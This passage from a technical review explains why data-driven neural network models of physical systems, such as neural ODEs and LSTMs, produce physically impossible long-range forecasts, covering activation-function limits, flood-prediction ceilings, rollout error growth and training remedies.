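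In another version, the digits started at random angles and turned at between 300 and 420 degrees per second. Here the model did continue the rotation past the training times, even though this task looks harder. A likely reason is that with a fixed start and speed, time alone determines the angle, so the model can learn which angle goes with which time without learning how the digit turns. This doesn't work when starts and speeds vary. Norcliffe and colleagues give a similar explanation, but add that seeing digits at many angles may also have helped the part of the network that processes images. They show examples of these forecasts but do not report errors for them.

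The latent ODEs that did worse after t = 25 on predator-prey systems may have had a similar problem, because their hidden state can reach new values even while the populations it represents repeat.

A long forecast can also succeed when the motion does not repeat. In *Long-time prediction of nonlinear parametrized dynamical systems*, Fatone, Fresca and Manzoni (2022) trained LSTM networks on a model of one prey and two predators whose populations settle at steady levels. The training data ended at t = 9.9 and covered 21 values, from 1 to 3, of a constant μ that sets both the prey's growth rate and the predators' death rate. One network takes time as an input and reproduces the populations within the training period for a new value of μ. Another predicts the next ten states from the last ten and μ, without time as an input, and then repeats this on its own output.

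For μ = 2.45, the forecast stayed accurate over a window ten times as long as the training period and reached the correct steady levels. The true system makes this easier because its oscillations near those levels halve in size about every 8 time units, so small errors tend to die away, whereas they persist in the two-species model. The test values of μ also lay within the training range, so the model did not have to extrapolate in μ.

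Ko and colleagues tested both a repeating and a non-repeating system. With homotopy training, the mean squared error for the predator-prey model was 0.0078 within the record and 0.0122 beyond it. For a double pendulum whose recorded motion did not repeat, it rose from 0.0098 to 10.3, about a thousandfold. Fitting the pendulum data better did not help, since gradient descent gave a higher error within the record (0.0161) but a similar one beyond it (9.4). One would expect this if the later states were unfamiliar, but the pendulum also has four state variables instead of two, and its data came from camera recordings, not a simulation.

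However, covering the cycle isn't enough by itself. Ko and colleagues also trained a hybrid model on the same predator-prey record, keeping the true terms for prey growth and predator death. With homotopy training, the hybrid fitted the record slightly better than the plain neural ODE, with an error of 0.0072. Beyond the record, its error averaged 0.077, about six times the plain neural ODE's, and varied widely between runs. The data covered the same region for both models, so the difference must come from the models or their training.

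### When outside influences change

An outside influence does not necessarily ruin a forecast if it continues as it did during training. Fatone and colleagues also forecast how a substance spreads in a current whose direction rotates steadily. Over a window 16 times as long as the training period, the forecasts kept the right timing and did not grow without bound, although the scale of some was off by up to about 20%.

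In *On the evolution of the concept of probability*, Le Mouël, Courtillot and colleagues (2026) trained an LSTM on noisy data from a damped oscillator under a regular external force, covering t = 0 to t = 40. The network fitted this period very well. At t = 40, the force changed in strength and frequency, and the network continued by using its own predictions as inputs. Its forecast gradually lost both the timing and the size of the true oscillations. Only the force in the equation of motion had changed, so the researchers conclude that the network had learned the patterns in its data rather than the mechanism behind them.

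That conclusion depends on the network's inputs. If they were only its own predictions of the position, they contained no information about the change in force, and even a physicist with the exact equation could not have forecast the result from them. The example also has no run in which the force stays the same after t = 40, so it does not separate the effect of the new force from the effect of feeding predictions back into the network.

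The training data may not have been enough to reveal the mechanism in any case. Once a damped oscillator has settled under a regular force of frequency ω, its position follows A cos(ωt − φ), with constant A and φ. That motion satisfies

dv/dt = −ω²x,

which is the equation of a spring with no friction and no external force. Apart from the brief period before the motion settles, a record of positions and velocities fits both descriptions equally well. They give different forecasts only when the force changes.

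In one climate experiment, the models did receive the changed influences as inputs. In *Limitations of Machine Learning Models in Extrapolating to a Changing Climate*, Reimers, ElGhawi and colleagues (2025) used a formula to simulate how much carbon plants absorb, given the light, carbon dioxide level, state of the vegetation and weather. Four of the researchers each built a different model to reproduce the results: a linear model, a simple neural network, an LSTM and an attention-based network. They trained the models on the climate from 1850 to the present and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than always predicting the average.

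All four models scored above 0.9 in cross-validation, which tests a model on parts of the data held back from training, and above 0.7 at sites on other continents. In a simulated future climate, three scored below 0.6, although the formula was the same. The models calculated carbon uptake from the conditions they were given, so accumulated forecast errors do not explain the low scores.

In the formula, the effects of temperature, dry air, soil moisture and vegetation level off under extreme conditions, while those of light and carbon dioxide do not. In most of the models, none of the effects levelled off. The LSTM extrapolated best, but Reimers and colleagues point out that its output has a built-in maximum, so it must level off whether or not the model learned this from the data.

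## What a neural network predicts where it has no data

A neural network applies the same formula to every input, so it returns a prediction even for inputs far outside its training data. One explanation of physically impossible forecasts is that infinitely many functions fit any finite set of observations, and the observations alone can't determine which is right outside the region they cover. The network's predictions there must therefore depend on its architecture and training. If neither reflects the physics of the system, those predictions will be physically possible only by chance.

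### Why the record cannot settle the question

As the spring example showed, adding a term that is zero throughout the record leaves the fit unchanged, whatever the term does elsewhere. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that a large enough network can match any continuous function as closely as desired within a bounded region, but as *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values* (2025) points out, the theorem guarantees nothing outside that region.

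Two quite ordinary functions can agree almost perfectly and then separate. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, compare sin x with the polynomial

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880.

Between −π and π, the sine and the polynomial never differ by more than 0.007. At x = 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

They also prove a limit on how well noisy data can distinguish two such candidates. Suppose the functions differ by ε (root mean square) within the record, and n measurements have random errors of typical size σ. Whatever test is used, there is at least one of the two functions that it identifies correctly with a probability of at most Φ(√n·ε/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the sine and the polynomial, ε is about 0.0015. With 100 measurements and errors of 0.1, the limit is 53%, barely better than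 chance. With a million measurements it is practically 100%, so these two can be told apart with enough data. But if two functions differ only outside the record, ε is zero and the limit stays at 50%, however many measurements are taken within the record.

The argument so far applies to every forecasting method, including a physicist's equations, which also fit the observed data and could also be wrong beyond it. Explaining why neural networks make physically impossible predictions requires knowing how they extrapolate.

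### Straight lines and constants

A network with one input and one hidden layer computes

f(x) = c + Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢx + bᵢ),

where each term of the sum is a unit, training sets the numbers a, b, c and w, and φ is a fixed curve called the activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Each ReLU unit bends once. To the right of the last bend, units with positive wᵢ are straight lines and the others are zero, so the whole network is a straight line. Another choice is tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Far to the right, every tanh unit sits at one end of its range, and the network is constant.

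Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, prove that the same holds for any number of layers and inputs. Along any direction away from the origin, a ReLU network approaches a linear function and a tanh network approaches a constant. Their proof doesn't establish how quickly this happens. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, give a rate for ReLU. In an infinitely wide two-layer network with an idealised form of training, the slope at distance t from the origin approaches its final value with an error that shrinks like 1/t. In their experiments with ordinary networks, straight lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions outside the data, so the predictions became nearly linear almost immediately beyond it.

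Ziyin and colleagues trained networks with 512 hidden units on sin x for x between −5 and 5, leaving a gap in the middle. Beyond the data, the ReLU network continued in a straight line and the tanh network levelled off. If x is time and sin x is the position of the frictionless mass on a spring, both forecasts are physically impossible. At t = 5, the mass is at −0.96 and moving right at a speed of 0.28. A ReLU network that matches both values and continues in a straight line predicts that the mass passes its furthest possible position, 1, at about t = 12 and keeps going. A tanh network predicts that the mass comes to rest, probably off-centre, where the spring would still be pulling on it.

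Aguilar and colleagues measured this failure in a tanh network with five hidden layers, trained on a sine wave from −π to π. Its average error, as a percentage of the sine's average size, was 0.3% in that range and 155.9% between π and 3π. A constant forecast of zero would have had an error of 100%, and a constant forecast at the wave's maximum or minimum would have had an error of 157%.

A network that levels off may not do so at a sensible value. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a network to fit x² between −3 and 3, where x² never exceeds 9. The network used the sigmoid, a curve like tanh that runs from 0 to 1. Outside the data, its predictions levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Ziyin and colleagues fitted networks to 25 measurements of one person's body temperature, taken over ten days and all between 35.5 and 37.5 °C. The ReLU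 and tanh networks both predicted that the temperature would be above 39 °C twenty days after the last measurement.

Many transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Rocha and colleagues found that a GELU network usually doesn't level off on either side, even though a single GELU unit is flat on one side and slopes in a straight line on the other. In their network for x², 34 units grew to the right and 30 to the left, so the output was a sloping line on both sides. At x = 200 the network returned about 1,100, whereas the true value is 40,000. The distance an object falls in a vacuum grows with the square of time, so such a network would predict that the object eventually stops accelerating.

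*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often converge to a constant as inputs move away from the training data, and that this constant is close to the best guess one could make without seeing any input. For a network trained on squared error, that guess is the average of the training data. Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference from straight-line growth partly to normalisation layers, which keep a network's internal values within bounds, and partly to inputs with many dimensions. Straight-line growth is therefore expected mainly from plain networks with few inputs, such as small neural ODEs.

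There is good evidence that the activation function causes these differences. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) trained three networks of the same size on the same record of soil settling. All three fitted the record to within 2 or 3 millimetres. Outside it, the ReLU network had a root-mean-square error of 104 millimetres. The tanh and sigmoid networks levelled off too early and had an error of 32 millimetres. Networks extrapolate well when their form matches the function they are learning. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks extrapolate linear functions well if the training data extend in every direction, and that tanh networks extrapolate tanh if the data cover a wide enough range. Networks with a squared activation extrapolate quadratic functions with two layers but not with four, because extra layers produce higher powers.

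A neural ODE reaches the region where its network is linear or constant only if the forecast enters new states. There it extrapolates the vector field, which gives the state's rate of change. If a tanh network makes the field constant, the state moves in a straight line at constant speed, which can carry a population below zero. If a ReLU network makes the field linear, the predicted values can grow exponentially.

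### A theory based on differential equations

Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, propose a more general explanation. They classify functions by the simplest differential equations they satisfy. Sine and cosine both satisfy y″ + y = 0, so they have the same structure. The exponential satisfies y′ = y, whose highest derivative is of lower order.

Dakhmouche and Gorji argue that a model needs building blocks with varied structures to extrapolate well. Their measure of structural variability combines the order of the equation with its algebraic type. For a linear equation, the type depends on the roots of a polynomial built from its coefficients. For example, the polynomial for y″ + y = 0 is D² + 1, and its imaginary roots correspond to oscillation. For a quadratic equation, the type depends on how many squared terms are positive, negative or absent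 once the equation is in its simplest form.

Their first proposition is that, for any model that lacks this variety and any chosen tolerance and distance, some smooth function fits the data within that tolerance but lies further than that distance from everything the model can produce. However, the proof assumes that every building block satisfies the same linear differential equation with constant coefficients, whatever values the parameters take. If that equation is y″ + y = 0, the model can produce only combinations of sin x and cos x, so its failure to produce other functions is unsurprising.

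Ordinary tanh networks don't satisfy this assumption, because changing w in tanh(wx) gives infinitely many independent functions, while a linear equation of order r has only r independent solutions. The proof therefore doesn't cover the networks the paper is meant to explain. The proof also measures distance by the largest gap on an interval that contains the data. That gap could lie between two data points, so the result isn't specifically about extrapolation.

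According to the second proposition, a tanh or sigmoid network converges exponentially to a constant "as it approaches the border of the training domain", but the proof shows this only as x goes to infinity. The result adds a rate to the limit that Ziyin and colleagues had proved for tanh. That rate depends on the weights and can be very slow, so forecasts just past the data can be far from the constant. For example, if the training data run from −1 to 1 and the network is the single unit tanh(0.1x), the output is still rising in almost a straight line at x = 1 and reaches 90% of its final value only near x = 15.

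Dakhmouche and Gorji also tested a modified network, a sum of smaller sigmoid networks with different depths. Outside the training range, its mean squared error on a sine wave was 0.082, compared with 1.172 for a standard network. The error also fell for a more complex periodic function (from 1.592 to 0.416) and for a quadratic (from 0.218 to 0.149), but it rose for tanh (from 0.0018 to 0.0076). On electricity data, the improvement was clear over the shortest forecast window (15.0 to 11.5) but very small over the longest (12.2 to 12.0).

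These results show that changing the architecture can improve extrapolation, but they don't confirm the theory. The modified network still consists of sigmoid units, so it too becomes constant far from the data. Its advantage on the sine must therefore come from its behaviour nearer the data. The paper doesn't report whether the two networks had the same number of parameters, so size may account for some of the gain.

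### A ceiling on predicted floods

In an LSTM, the activation function puts an exact limit on every prediction. The network keeps a memory, c, and updates it at each step:

new c = f × (old c) + i × g,  h = o × tanh(new c).

Here g is new information, with values between −1 and 1. The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old memory stays, how much new information enters, and how much of the memory reaches the output. The tanh keeps each hidden value h between −1 and 1. The prediction is usually a weighted sum of these values plus a constant, so it cannot exceed that constant plus the sum of the weights' absolute values, however extreme the input.

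Hydrologists use LSTMs to predict river flow from weather, and a model with a ceiling on its output can't predict the full size of a flood that exceeds it. In *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024) trained one LSTM on 531 American river basins together and a separate one on each basin. In the test period, only 10 observed flows were above the joint model's ceiling, but more than 6,000 were above the ceilings of the separate models. Training on more varied rivers produces larger weights, which raise the ceiling.

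Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, tested LSTMs on unusually heavy rain in Switzerland. They trained five networks on 196 catchments, then replaced the rain on some of the wettest days with amounts expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years. The most runoff a network could predict was, on average, 73 millimetres a day, measured as a depth of water over the whole catchment. The highest prediction was 60 millimetres, in response to 304 millimetres of rain in one day.

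Even 1,000 millimetres of rain a day for five days did not raise the predicted flow above 60 millimetres a day. At most 300 of the 5,000 millimetres would leave by river during the storm, and the catchment would have to hold nearly all the rest, a layer averaging about 4.7 metres deep. No Swiss storm comes close, but the same pattern appeared with realistic rain. In the three storms with the most runoff, the 300-year event had 39% more rain than the 50-year event, but the LSTMs predicted only 6% more flow. Hydrologists would expect the share of rain that runs off to increase as the ground fills with water.

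The limit on tanh explains the ceiling of 73 but not why predictions stopped at 60. In one-day storms, at most about three quarters of the tanh values were close to their limits. Baste and colleagues found that the gates were also responsible, because the input gate kept out most of the new information or the forget gate discarded most of the old.

Larger networks and more varied data raised both limits, but predictions still stayed well below the largest recorded flows:

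| Hidden units | Training data | Largest recorded flow (mm/day) | Ceiling (mm/day) | Highest prediction (mm/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Swiss | 183 | 73 | 60 |
| 256 | Swiss | 183 | 120 | 76 |
| 64 | Swiss and US | 299 | 115 | 84 |
| 256 | Swiss and US | 299 | 193 | 110 |

The researchers also tried giving large errors more weight in the loss. This raised the ceiling from 73 to 110, but it raised the highest prediction for the three main storms only from 60 to 63. A newer type of LSTM with an exponential gate did worse, at 52, and replacing the tanh with a function with no upper limit made training unstable.

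A lack of data cannot be the whole cause, because the original Swiss record included 66 days with flows above 73. The tanh guarantees a ceiling, but training determines its height and could have raised it by producing larger weights. Baste and colleagues suggest that larger weights would have reduced the training loss very little, since those days made up only about 0.01% of the data.

A hybrid model, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a conventional runoff model that conserves water, has no such ceiling. Its predictions for the three storms rose by 51%, but it was slightly less accurate than the LSTMs in ordinary conditions. When the hybrid extrapolates, its predicted runoff grows roughly in proportion to rain, because the conventional part consists of reservoirs that drain in proportion to their contents.

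### Giving the network a suitable form

If a network's form determines what it predicts beyond its training data, a form that matches the system should extrapolate well. Aguilar and colleagues gave their tanh network sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x. Its error between π and 3π fell from 155.9% to 0.3%, while its error in the training range stayed the same. Every point outside the training range has the same inputs as some point inside it, so the network no longer has to extrapolate.

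Pretraining can also supply the form of an extrapolation. Aguilar and colleagues gave TimesFM, a forecasting model already trained on many other series, data from the polynomial instead of the sine, and it still continued the data as a sine wave.

Ziyin and colleagues built repetition into the activation function. Their Snake function, x + sin²(ax)/a, is a straight line with a regular ripple. A network with this activation continued a sine wave at the right frequency, though with a slightly wrong amplitude, and its predictions of body temperature stayed within the normal range. They prove that a wide enough Snake network can approximate any continuous periodic function over the whole real line.

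Suitable weights exist under the theorem, but training may not find them. In *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022) found that Snake and other periodic activations consistently failed to extrapolate in their tests, and that traditional sequence models did better. One likely difficulty is that the formula for each Snake unit includes a linear term, so the forecast will eventually pass any bound unless the slopes of all the units cancel exactly.

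A nearly correct form can also be hard to recognise as wrong. In another experiment by Aguilar and colleagues, sine and cosine inputs with a frequency 10% too low gave an average error of 0.004 in the training range, lower than the 0.008 from the correct frequency. Outside that range, the error was 0.258 with the wrong frequency and 0.008 with the correct one.

Whether a model with a suitable form is still purely data-driven depends on what the modeller supplied. Xu and colleagues improved a network's predictions of bodies moving under gravity by giving it, for each pair of bodies, a mass times the vector between them, divided by the cube of their distance. That is the law of gravity apart from a constant, so the model is not purely data-driven. The network that receives sin x and cos x is not purely data-driven either, because those inputs fix the period in advance. A Snake network that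 learns its own frequency is more borderline, but it still counts as purely data-driven because its assumption that things repeat is no more specific than a ReLU network's assumption that they continue in straight lines. Purely data-driven models can therefore sometimes extrapolate well.

Data can help in choosing a form if some of the data lie beyond the training range. In 300 trials, Aguilar and colleagues had a procedure choose inputs for data from a sine wave. The options were a sine and cosine set, two polynomial sets, and plain x. Using cross-validation within the training range, the procedure chose correctly in 81.3% of trials and picked a polynomial in the rest. Using a test on a short stretch just past the range, it chose correctly every time, but only because the researchers had included the right form among the options.

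## How a model's own errors grow when fed back as input

During a rollout, a model's predictions become its inputs, so an error at one step affects every later step. This is the standard explanation of why long forecasts fail. It accounts well for their loss of accuracy, but it does not by itself explain why some become physically impossible.

### How fast errors can grow

Suppose the true state moves from x to F(x) in one step, while a forecast that has reached a slightly different state y moves to G(y). The new error is

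G(y) − F(x) = [G(y) − G(x)] + [G(x) − F(x)].

The second bracket is the one-step error, which the model makes even when its input is correct. Let s be its largest size along the true path. The first bracket is the effect of the error already in the input. If L is the largest factor by which the model stretches the difference between two inputs, this effect is at most L times the old error. The largest possible error after n steps, e(n), therefore follows

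e(n+1) = L·e(n) + s.

If the forecast starts from the correct state, this adds up to s(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1), or ns when L = 1.

Small changes in L have a large effect on the bound. With s = 0.001, the bound after 100 steps is 2.61 for L = 1.05 and 0.1 for L = 1. For L = 0.95, it stays below 0.02 for a forecast of any length, because each step removes at least 5% of the old error. On a spring whose state traces a circle of radius 1, an error above 2 would put the forecast outside the circle, with more energy than the mass has. Actual errors are usually well below the bound, because most are multiplied by less than L at each step and some cancel.

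*Small Models, Strong Priors* (Sankaran, Wang and Perdikaris, 2026) uses the same formula to explain why its network did worse in longer forecasts. Across eight simulated physical systems, the network's average rank among six models slipped from 1.94 for one-step accuracy to 3.00 for steps 21 to 60. It kept its lead on systems such as sound waves scattering in a maze, where the paper puts L at 1 or below.

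### Training on correct inputs

One-step training normally uses true past values as inputs, a method known as teacher forcing. This training directly lowers s, the error added at each step, but its loss has no term for L, the factor by which existing errors grow at each step. In a rollout, the inputs contain errors that were absent from training, a mismatch called exposure bias.

*Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (Farenga and Manzoni, 2026) proves a version of the bound for the training loss. Over N steps covering a time T, the mean squared error of a rollout is at most N²e^(2ΛT) times the one-step loss, where Λ measures how sharply the learned rate of change varies between states. Even when Λ = 0, equal one-step errors in the same direction add up, giving a 100-step rollout a mean squared error about 3,400 times the one-step loss. Errors add up the same way in the example above,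 where L = 1 allowed the error to grow from 0.001 to 0.1.

### Why growth alone does not make a forecast impossible

A perfect model can also have an L above 1. Small differences in the Lorenz system grow at an average rate of about 0.9 per time unit, so over a step of 0.05 time units they grow by a factor of e^0.045, or 1.046. A perfect model of this system must therefore have an L of at least 1.046, close to the 1.05 that gave such a large bound. But its forecasts stay on the attractor, so its error stops growing once it reaches about the width of the attractor.

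The true system also pulls displaced states back towards the attractor. A learned model must do the same, but its training data lie almost entirely on the attractor and contain little information about how displaced states move. Error growth produces an impossible forecast only when errors carry the state out of the region covered by the training data and the learned map fails to bring it back.

As the spring example showed, a record of the unit circle does not determine the motion off the circle. One family of vector fields that fits the record perfectly is

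dx/dt = v + cx(r² − 1),  dv/dt = −x + cv(r² − 1),

where r is the distance from the centre and c is any constant. The distance changes at the rate cr(r² − 1), which is zero on the circle. Now suppose an error moves the state outwards by 0.001. With c = −0.1, the state returns to the circle, and the displacement halves about every 3.5 time units. With c = 0.1, the displacement grows, slowly at first, and r reaches infinity after about 31 time units, or five cycles. Both fields are wrong, since the true spring has c = 0 and stays at whatever distance it has reached.

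### Comparing new errors with amplified ones

Biswas (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Accuracy and Rollout Stability of Temporal Surrogate Models*, measured one-step errors and their growth in five types of network, all trained with teacher forcing. Three output the next state directly: a plain feed-forward network, an LSTM, and a temporal convolutional network, which combines values from a window of past states. The other two, a neural ODE and a network called CoRD, learn a rate of change. CoRD adds three small changes to the current state in each step.

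The test systems were a double pendulum, the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation (a one-dimensional model of chaotic waves) and Kolmogorov flow (a two-dimensional fluid driven by a steady force). For the last two, an autoencoder compressed each state into a short list of numbers, which the networks then forecast. The table gives the median squared error over the early part of the forecast and over the whole of it.

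| Network | Double pendulum | Chaotic waves | Kolmogorov flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0.026 → 3.230 | 0.052 → 0.241 | 0.156 → 0.158 |
| LSTM | 0.670 → 6.691 | 0.058 → 0.344 | 0.256 → 0.300 |
| Convolutional | 1.300 → 5.840 | 0.063 → 0.701 | 0.192 → 0.189 |
| Neural ODE | 0.001 → 0.821 | 0.051 → 0.110 | 0.132 → 0.130 |
| CoRD | 0.001 → 0.831 | 0.050 → 0.095 | 0.132 → 0.130 |

The results for the chaotic waves fit the feedback explanation best. All five networks had similar errors early on, but over the whole forecast the worst network's error was seven times the best network's. In Kolmogorov flow the errors hardly grew, so the differences in error between networks were there almost from the start.

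Biswas intended the networks to have similar numbers of parameters, but for the chaotic waves, the listed layer sizes give the LSTM about three times as many as the feed-forward network, and the convolutional network far fewer. Even when Biswas tuned each type separately, the two networks that learn a rate of change still did best.

Biswas computed each network's Jacobian at states from the true data for the waves and the fluid. If the same step were repeated, small errors would eventually grow if the size of the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue was above 1 and shrink if it was below 1. It was typically above 1 for the feed-forward network and below 1 for the LSTM. Yet when Biswas slightly displaced a state and ran the LSTM on its own output, the gap between the original and displaced forecasts grew faster than in most of the other networks.

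According to Biswas, the LSTM's large one-step errors carried it into states where it amplified differences. That would be direct evidence for the missing step. But an LSTM also has a memory, and the Jacobian measured only how the current state affected the next prediction, so differences could have grown through the memory without the forecast reaching unfamiliar states.

The distributions of predicted states are clearer evidence that forecasts left the visited region. In Kolmogorov flow, the feed-forward network produced too many states with high enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid swirls. For the chaotic waves, the LSTM's states spread more widely than the real ones.

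Biswas also removed parts of CoRD one at a time. Accuracy fell most when the model predicted the next state directly instead of a change to the current one. This fits the recursion. If a model adds a change hf(x) to the state over a step h, and f stretches differences by a factor of at most K, then L is at most 1 + hK, which is close to 1 for short steps. A network that outputs the whole next state has to learn to keep L near 1.

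### Temporary growth from a series of stable steps

A spectral radius below 1 guarantees that errors eventually die away only if every step has the same Jacobian, and even then they can grow first. For example, the matrix with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.9, but it turns an initial error of (0, 1) into (n·0.9ⁿ⁻¹, 0.9ⁿ) after n steps. The error nearly quadruples by step 10 and doesn't fall below its original size until about step 35.

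When the Jacobian changes from step to step, errors can keep growing. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) and the matrix with rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5) both have only the eigenvalue 0.5, but alternating them multiplies some errors by about 4.5 every two steps.

Pervez and Locatello (2026), in *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts*, propose that this kind of growth causes many rollouts to fail. They add two penalties to the one-step loss. One favours Jacobians that are normal, meaning their directions of stretching are at right angles and cannot combine to produce temporary growth. The other favours Jacobians that commute, so the order of two steps makes no difference. Jacobians with both properties share the same directions, so the eigenvalues alone control the growth.

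One test of the penalties used the Korteweg-de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water and is not chaotic. The models tested included a Fourier neural operator, a network that processes a field partly as a sum of waves. Without penalties, its squared error one step ahead was 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, about a quarter of the error with penalties. By step 200, its normalised error was about 0.3 without penalties and 0.0015 with them. A model with a lower one-step error can therefore have a much larger error after many steps.

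A second type of network showed the same reversal. Pervez and Locatello trained it on single waves and tested it on up to three at once. At step 50, its error was lower without penalties (0.0002) than with them (0.016), but by step 5,000 it was higher without them (1.8, compared with 0.061).

In one experiment on a simplified model of atmospheric flow, two networks, one with penalties and one without, had almost the same error after one step. After 60 steps, the root-mean-square error without penalties had reached between 3 and 6, in units where the vorticity, or local spin, of the real flow varies by about 1. The predicted vorticity must then have been at least two to five times its normal size. This is physically impossible because the simulated flow has friction and no driving force, so its mean squared vorticity can only fall. With penalties, the error stayed below 1 for all 200 steps.

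These results show that the penalties work, but not that they work by limiting temporary growth. Both penalties also fall when the Jacobian gets smaller, so part of the benefit may come from a lower L. The paper's theorem doesn't settle this, because it assumes that every step shrinks every error, which rules out temporary growth. It shows only that errors can die away faster when the Jacobians are nearly normal and nearly commute.

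### When the error is mostly timing

Feedback can also make a forecast wrong without making it physically impossible. In *Autoregressive rollout error in latent-space reduced-order models of bluff-body wakes*, Samanta and Behera (2026) studied the regular trail of vortices behind a cylinder. An autoencoder compressed each simulated flow field from 24,576 numbers to four or eight. An LSTM then learned, using teacher forcing, to predict the next set of numbers from the previous 20 sets. The rollout covered the last 40% of each record, about 30 cycles.

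The researchers separated errors in the size of the predicted oscillations from errors in their timing. Timing accounted for 97 to 98% of the error in the four main cases, while the predicted size was off by less than 0.15%. The error grew because the predicted cycle ran slightly too fast or too slow. If the forecast is A cos(ωt + φ) and the truth is A cos(ωt), their difference is

−2A sin(φ/2) sin(ωt + φ/2),

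or roughly −Aφ sin(ωt) when φ is small. A phase error φ that grows steadily therefore gives an oscillating error that also grows steadily.

This pattern arises because the vortex trail is a stable cycle. If an error changes the size of the oscillation, the flow tends to return to the cycle. A good model learns this, so the error shrinks, as it does when L is below 1. An error along the cycle only moves the forecast to an earlier or later state of the same motion. Nothing corrects these timing errors, so they add up, as they do when L = 1.

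The total drift was only 0.003 to 0.005 of a cycle. At that rate, the forecast would take thousands of cycles to fall half a cycle out of step, and every state it predicted would still be physically possible.

One-step accuracy did not predict how much a model would drift. Samanta and Behera trained 40 LSTMs on the same data from different random starting weights, and all had a one-step error of about 10⁻⁶. From the start of the rollout to the end, the error grew by a factor of 5.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0. The correlation between this growth and the one-step error was −0.06. With 40 models, a true correlation stronger than about 0.4 is unlikely.

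Phase drift can also occur without feedback. The researchers fitted a sum of sine waves to the compressed data, with time as the only input, so this model never used its own output. Its phase still drifted steadily, between 1.7 and 19.8 times as fast as the LSTM's, because the fitted frequency was slightly wrong.

The study covers only two-dimensional flows and one type of forecasting network. When the simulated fluid was much less viscous, the trail became irregular and the separation into size and timing no longer worked.

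### Training on the model's own errors

If exposure bias causes long forecasts to fail, training on imperfect inputs should improve them. Sankaran and colleagues tested eight versions of this remedy on a simulation of turbulent, radiating gas. They started from a model trained with teacher forcing and continued its training in different ways:

- Scheduled sampling gradually replaces true inputs with the model's predictions.
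- Full unrolling runs the model on its own output and adjusts the parameters for their effect on every step.
- Pushforward training also runs the model on its own output, but adjusts the parameters only for their effect on the last step.

The table shows the median errors for three of the eight versions, each using eight steps. A forecast that always predicts the average of the field would score 1.

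| Training | One step | Steps 2–8 | Steps 9–26 | Steps 27–56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing only | 0.147 | 0.380 | 0.787 | 1.024 |
| Scheduled sampling | 0.151 | 0.316 | 0.654 | 0.874 |
| Full unrolling | 0.160 | 0.319 | 0.646 | 0.897 |
| Pushforward | 0.185 | 0.371 | 0.678 | 0.966 |

All eight versions had lower errors than teacher forcing alone in all three later periods but slightly higher median errors one step ahead. Sankaran and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between s and L. In the earlier example, doubling s to 0.002 while lowering L from 1.05 to 1.02 would raise the bound at 10 steps from 0.013 to 0.022 but lower it at 100 steps from 2.61 to 0.62.

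The experiment supports exposure bias as one cause of the errors, but the improvement over the last period was only 6 to 15%. Part of that improvement may come from damping, because training over several steps can encourage muted forecasts, which tend to have lower squared error. These scores don't show whether the predicted flows became more realistic.

The models diverged on a simulation of thermal convection even after training on their own output. Sankaran and colleagues attribute this to chaos, which prevents L from falling below e^(λh), where λ is the system's largest Lyapunov exponent and h is the time step. That limit explains why the forecast drifts from the true flow, but not why predicted values leave the physical range, because the real flow amplifies differences at the same rate and its values stay within that range.

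Another remedy adds random noise to the inputs while keeping the correct next state as the target. This trains the model to undo displacements, even if the real system would preserve them. Suppose a linear model learns the spring's one-step rule from points on the unit circle, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to both position and velocity. Position and velocity each have a variance of 0.5 on the circle, so the rule with the lowest squared error is the correct one multiplied by 0.5/(0.5 + 0.01), or about 0.98. Each step then shrinks both old errors and the motion itself by about 2%, leaving the swing at 14% of its original size after 100 steps. A nonlinear network could instead keep the motion going by learning to return displaced states to the circle, but a real frictionless spring would stay at its new amplitude.

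Training noise should not correct phase drift, because a state displaced along a cycle looks like a correct state at a different time. Samanta and Behera tested this with 40 LSTMs at four noise levels, including none. At every level, the error grew by an average factor of 6 to 8 during the rollout. So noise can help a model return to the visited region, but it doesn't correct the speed at which the model moves through it.

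### Stability that comes from the numerical solver

A model trained on long rollouts may produce stable forecasts without having learned the true dynamics. Farenga and Manzoni begin their argument for this with a system that decays to rest, dx/dt = λx, where λ has a negative real part. The model has the same form, with a learned constant μ in place of λ. The simplest solver, the explicit Euler method, advances the model in fixed steps of length h, multiplying the state by 1 + μh at each step.

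The true values shrink towards zero. If |1 + μh| is less than 1, the predicted values do too, and the sum of all squared errors is finite. The training loss is that sum divided by the number of steps, so it tends to zero as the rollout gets longer, even if μ is wrong. If |1 + μh| is greater than 1, the predictions and the loss grow without bound. In the limit, the loss depends only on whether the numerical solution is stable, not on whether μ is close to λ.

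A model that makes physically impossible predictions can pass this test. Suppose a population dies out with λ = −1, and the model has μ = −15 with a step of 0.1. Euler's method then multiplies the predicted population by −0.5 at each step, so every other prediction is negative. For a starting population of 1, the squared errors never add up to more than about 5.5, however long the rollout is. Averaged over 1,000 steps, the loss is only 0.0055.

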